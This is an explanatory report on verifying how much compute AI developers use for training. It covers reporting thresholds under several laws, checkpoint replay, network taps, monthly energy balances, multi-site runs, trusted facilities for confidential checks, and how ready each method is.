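| Rule | Main threshold | Compute declared? | Place declared? | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 10^25 FLOP for notification | Yes | No | AI Office and national authorities |
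| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster with 10^20 operations per second | Yes, for clusters | Yes, for clusters | Federal government |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Safety plans are public |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Safety plans are public |

The EU therefore collects the energy use of training runs and of data centres, but not which data centres each run used. The Commission could connect the two by adding fields for the sites, the dates and the chip-hours at each site to the developer's form.

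### What a verifier has to establish

A developer can deceive a verifier by describing its work falsely or leaving some of it out. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into separate tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that known facilities did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden facilities. They use "large-scale" to mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

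Anyone trying to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. A flawless check of a declared run is of little use if nobody knows what another 10,000 chips were doing. Finding hidden facilities depends mainly on outside observation and chip records. The methods below apply to facilities the verifier already knows about.

### Logging a run and repeating parts of it

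In 2023 Yonadav Shavit published an early proposal, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the fingerprints with the developer's records. Later versions work roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the partly trained model. It also keeps the code and the data in the order it used them.
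2. The developer immediately sends the verifier a hash of each record. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. The developer therefore can't rewrite its records later, and the verifier learns no secrets.
3. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

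Suppose the developer divides its 36-day run into 10,000 segments of about five minutes each. As with sampling chips, if 5% of the segments are false, repeating 59 segments chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about seven hours per segment, or 17 days for all 59. For a model with a trillion parameters, the 10,000 checkpoints would fill 100 petabytes at perhaps 10 terabytes each, but the hard drives would cost far less than the chips.

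If only one segment is false, the 59 tests will almost certainly miss it. Someone could exploit this by joining records from two different runs, which would leave a break in only one segment. Baker and colleagues recommend fully repeating a few segments and also running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.

A developer that has not done the declared training might also invent a record that passes the repetition test. The main defences are a random starting point and a random order for the data, which make it hard to prepare a false history. Verifiers can also check whether each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used to train it, as real models tend to do. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, so new kinds of deception remain possible.

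Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model produces answers during training and learns from their scores. Much of the data doesn't exist until the run is under way, so the verifier can't shuffle it in advance. A method that works only for a fixed set of texts would leave out a large part of modern training, because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

Honest runs can also fail to match exactly, because computers round numbers after each addition, and adding them in a different order gives a slightly different result. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that exact repetition is possible if the operator records the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed at a time. Its author has shown this for inference with Qwen3 4B, a small model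 with four billion parameters, but the software used is slow and doesn't yet cover training.

### Network traffic

Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates constantly. Chips that serve customers also exchange a lot of data within a small group, but each group sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent large training runs instead of detecting them. Chips would work in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside.

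If each group of chips could send at most 10 megabytes per second, it could still output 500,000 tokens of text per second, which takes only about 2 megabytes per second. But the full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model is about 2 terabytes and would take more than two days to send, while an ordinary training run exchanges updates every few seconds or minutes. Inspectors would need access to the cables, but not to the company's code. The limit would be less suitable for a site that generates video, and it would become somewhat less effective as developers learn to train with smaller or less frequent updates.

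A network tap records traffic without interfering with it. Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use such devices, but AI servers produce far more data. Baker and colleagues estimate that a server's outside connection carries around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. The connections between individual chips are about ten times as fast, and tapping them would require redesigning hardware that is often proprietary.

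*A system overview* proposes that the taps send out only hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic or a way to reproduce it. The verifier could later pick some hashes and ask to test the data behind them. Taps don't work if data can bypass them, so guards or cameras would have to watch the cables, and sensors would have to check for radio signals. For training, the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or read its fast internal network. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether simple optical splitters can work at those speeds.

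Verifiers could also test a machine's memory by filling it with random data and then asking for pieces of that data back. If the machine returns them quickly enough, it has no room for an undeclared model. The draft estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of a few hundred chips, and hours for its solid-state drives. The chips could do no other work during the test.

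### A monthly balance of compute and electricity

Rerunning segments of the declared training run can confirm that run, but it doesn't show what the chips did the rest of the time. To check that, the verifier can compare the site's total computing time and electricity use with what the declared work would require.

Take the 100 MW site with 81,000 H100s. In a month of 30 days it has 58.3 million chip-hours. The operator declares a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, some inference, and some idle time. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour at 16 bits, so:

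chip-hours for the run = 5 × 10^25 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 35.1 million

The power figures for inference and idle chips below are assumptions.

| Declared use | Chip-hours (million) | Power per chip (kW) | Expected energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 35.1 | 1.23 | 43.2 |
| Inference | 15.0 | 0.90 | 13.5 |
| Idle or under repair | 8.2 | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| Total | 58.3 | | 60.0 |

Suppose the meter reads 62.0 GWh. The extra 2.0 GWh might mean some of the "idle" chips were training. A chip uses 0.83 kilowatts more when training than when idle, so the extra energy would account for 2.4 million chip-hours of training, enough for 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Over a year at that rate, the total would be about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or four times the EU's notification threshold.

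The difference might also come entirely from an error in the expected figure. If inference used 1.03 kilowatts per chip instead of 0.90, that would explain the whole gap. Good electricity meters are accurate to within about 1%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the expected figure. The next table shows how much training could go undetected for an error of a given size.

| Error in expected energy | Chip-hours hidden per month | FLOP hidden per month | FLOP hidden per year |
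|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 million | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 5% | 3.6 million | 5.2 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 7.2 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

With an error of 10%, the site could complete a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. Even an error of 1% would allow a hidden run above the EU's threshold. With Rubin chips at 8 bits, the same 100 MW would allow a hidden run seven to nine times as large.

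Electricity use is also a poor measure of how efficiently the chips worked. If the declared run actually reached a utilisation of 44%, it needed only 31.9 million chip-hours, which leaves 3.2 million for other work. The chips would have been busy throughout in either case, so the meter reading might hardly change. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from less than 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, which uses electricity without adding to the declared total.

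A verifier who assumed that every operator is highly efficient would wrongly suspect honest operators who are less efficient. An operator with a utilisation of 35% would need 40.1 million chip-hours for the run, and a verifier who assumed 44% would treat 8.2 million of them as unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest giving less efficient operators technical help to improve. Timing the repeated segments on the same kind of chip would probably be better, because this gives an estimate for the actual run instead of an industry average.

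Meters on individual servers would reduce the error further, since a meter for the whole building also measures fans, pumps and ordinary processors. They could show how each server's power use changes from second to second, which often differs between training and inference. *A system overview* describes a demonstration built by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude reads such data and judges what a machine is doing. How well this works against an operator that deliberately disguises its power use is still unknown. Checks would also need to allow for some natural variation, since the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

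### Runs spread over several sites

A training run can be split across several sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million H100-hours. A developer might do 50 million at its main campus, 15 million at a second campus with a fast fibre connection, and the last 5 million, for reinforcement learning, at a rented site abroad. Most of the training would take place at the first site, but the finished model would come from the third.

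The declaration should therefore list every site, with the dates, chip-hours and energy for each. In this example, the main campus would account for about 62 GWh, the second for 18 and the rented site for 6. Health researchers need this breakdown because each site draws on different power stations. Verifiers need it to check that each part fits into the monthly balance of its own site and that the parts add up to the whole run.

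The sum is only a weak check for a missing site. If the developer left out the second campus, the remaining 55 million chip-hours would imply 51% utilisation. That is high but possible, so it would justify questions but not an accusation.

Scher and Thiergart consider distributed training one of the main difficulties for any agreement. Without restrictions, developers have good reason to use a few very large sites. If an agreement banned large runs, a government that wanted to cheat might combine many sites with about 5,000 chips each, or use a small share of the chips at many declared sites. An error of 1% at the 100 MW site would hide about 1,000 chips working all month, and ten such sites would hide 10,000. A rule that counts only machines in one data centre, as the American order did, would miss both methods. Verifiers would have to monitor fairly small sites and add up the unexplained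 chip-hours across all sites.

A regulator's right of entry stops at the border, so when a training run is spread across several countries, each government might be able to check only the part in its own territory.

### The confidentiality problem

To repeat a training segment, the verifier's computer needs the model, the code and the data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. A government is unlikely to give them to a rival, and a company may not want to give them to its own regulator.

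Baker and colleagues propose a small data centre that both sides would help secure. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, so that it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the room around them, including the cables, radio signals and anything people carried out. Only a very short answer, such as "match" or "no match", would leave the room. This has a precedent in nuclear arms control, where researchers have built devices that measure a warhead's radiation and give inspectors only a yes or no, so that the inspectors learn nothing about the design.

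The design in *A system overview* assumes that neither side can trust the other's chips. It would put three small clusters inside the inspected facility. Each side would trust one of them, and a third party would trust the other. All three would get the same data, and a result could leave only if all three produced it. A machine could still be rigged to leak a single bit of information by failing, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

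There is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip has no hidden functions, so such precautions may be justified. According to the draft, arms control researchers have worked on jointly trusted electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Every large data centre could have one of these facilities, so that the secrets never leave the building, but each additional facility is another place where they could leak. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard, but companies would have to send them their models.

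Other designs would put the trusted part next to the chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a "guarantee processor" that shares a sealed case with the AI chip and monitors all data going in and out. Many of these processors could together certify that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its keys. Governments could also program it to block certain training runs, which goes well beyond verification. Whoever controlled the rules could stop a company's work, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that changing the rules might require the consent of several states.

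A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a trusted machine. It shows mathematically that a calculation is correct and reveals nothing else about it. Generating one is still very slow. In one experiment, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. That is roughly 2,000 times as long as the calculation itself should take, so this method is practical only for small samples.

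### How close these methods are to use

Researchers have built or tested several parts of such a system since Shavit's proposal, but no one appears to have publicly demonstrated all the parts working together at a large site.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating training segments | Limited experiments on false records | A good method for reinforcement learning, and a large trial |
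| Exact repetition of inference | A demonstration with a small model | Speed |
| Network taps | Commercial products for other industries | A version that rivals can trust, at AI speeds |
| Compute and electricity balance | Methods for calculating it, and a demonstration of automatic classification | Small enough errors, and trials against deliberate deception |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Simpler devices for nuclear warheads | A working facility |

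Estimates of readiness differ partly because they assume different opponents. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that most methods needed years of research and called jointly trusted computers "a tall order". They were more hopeful about limits on network speed, which need only small changes to existing equipment. They also thought engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years. That time has passed, and no such device appears to be on sale. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure.

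Baker and colleagues see plausible answers to every problem they identified, but say their technical methods will probably remain possible to evade until research makes substantial progress. They consider whistleblowers and staff interviews the options most ready to use. A large AI project involves hundreds of people, and a false declaration would contradict what many of them know. To protect informants, a company could be required to send staff regularly to the verifier's office, so that nobody would stand out by going there. The US reward programme for reporting securities fraud awarded about $600 million in 2023. Such programmes are much weaker in a country where informants fear for their families, or where only a few loyal people know about the cheating.

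There are good reasons to doubt that any of this would work between rival powers. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so the amount that can be hidden within a 5% error becomes more dangerous every year. Baker and colleagues accept this and argue that verification can only oversee the most advanced models for a time, while societies prepare for the abilities to spread. *A system overview* adds that a correct FLOP total is little help in checking compliance with most of the rules governments might want, such as a ban on particular uses. It proposes keeping evidence of every calculation, which would be far more intrusive.

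A hash may fail to match because of deliberate deception, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. An agreement will soon collapse if one side treats every mismatch as cheating, but excusing them all would let the other side cheat and blame the equipment. The draft calls for tests to learn what normal faults look like, and for a procedure, agreed in advance, that reveals more information at each stage of a dispute.

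Repeated checks help verification, because a government that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection every time. If each monthly check had only a 20% chance of exposing a hidden run, and the checks were independent, the government would have about a 7% chance of avoiding detection for a year. But the checks may not be independent, since a trick that works in January will probably also work in February.

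Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often replace missing technology. A domestic regulator therefore has less need of these methods. It could start with the logs of the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks. These logs typically record who used which chips and when. The regulator could require companies to keep them along with their checkpoints, then compare the logs with the utility's meter readings and question engineers, who would face penalties for false statements. A determined government could fake all of this evidence, but a company would need its own staff and any outside firm that ran the data centre to stay silent.
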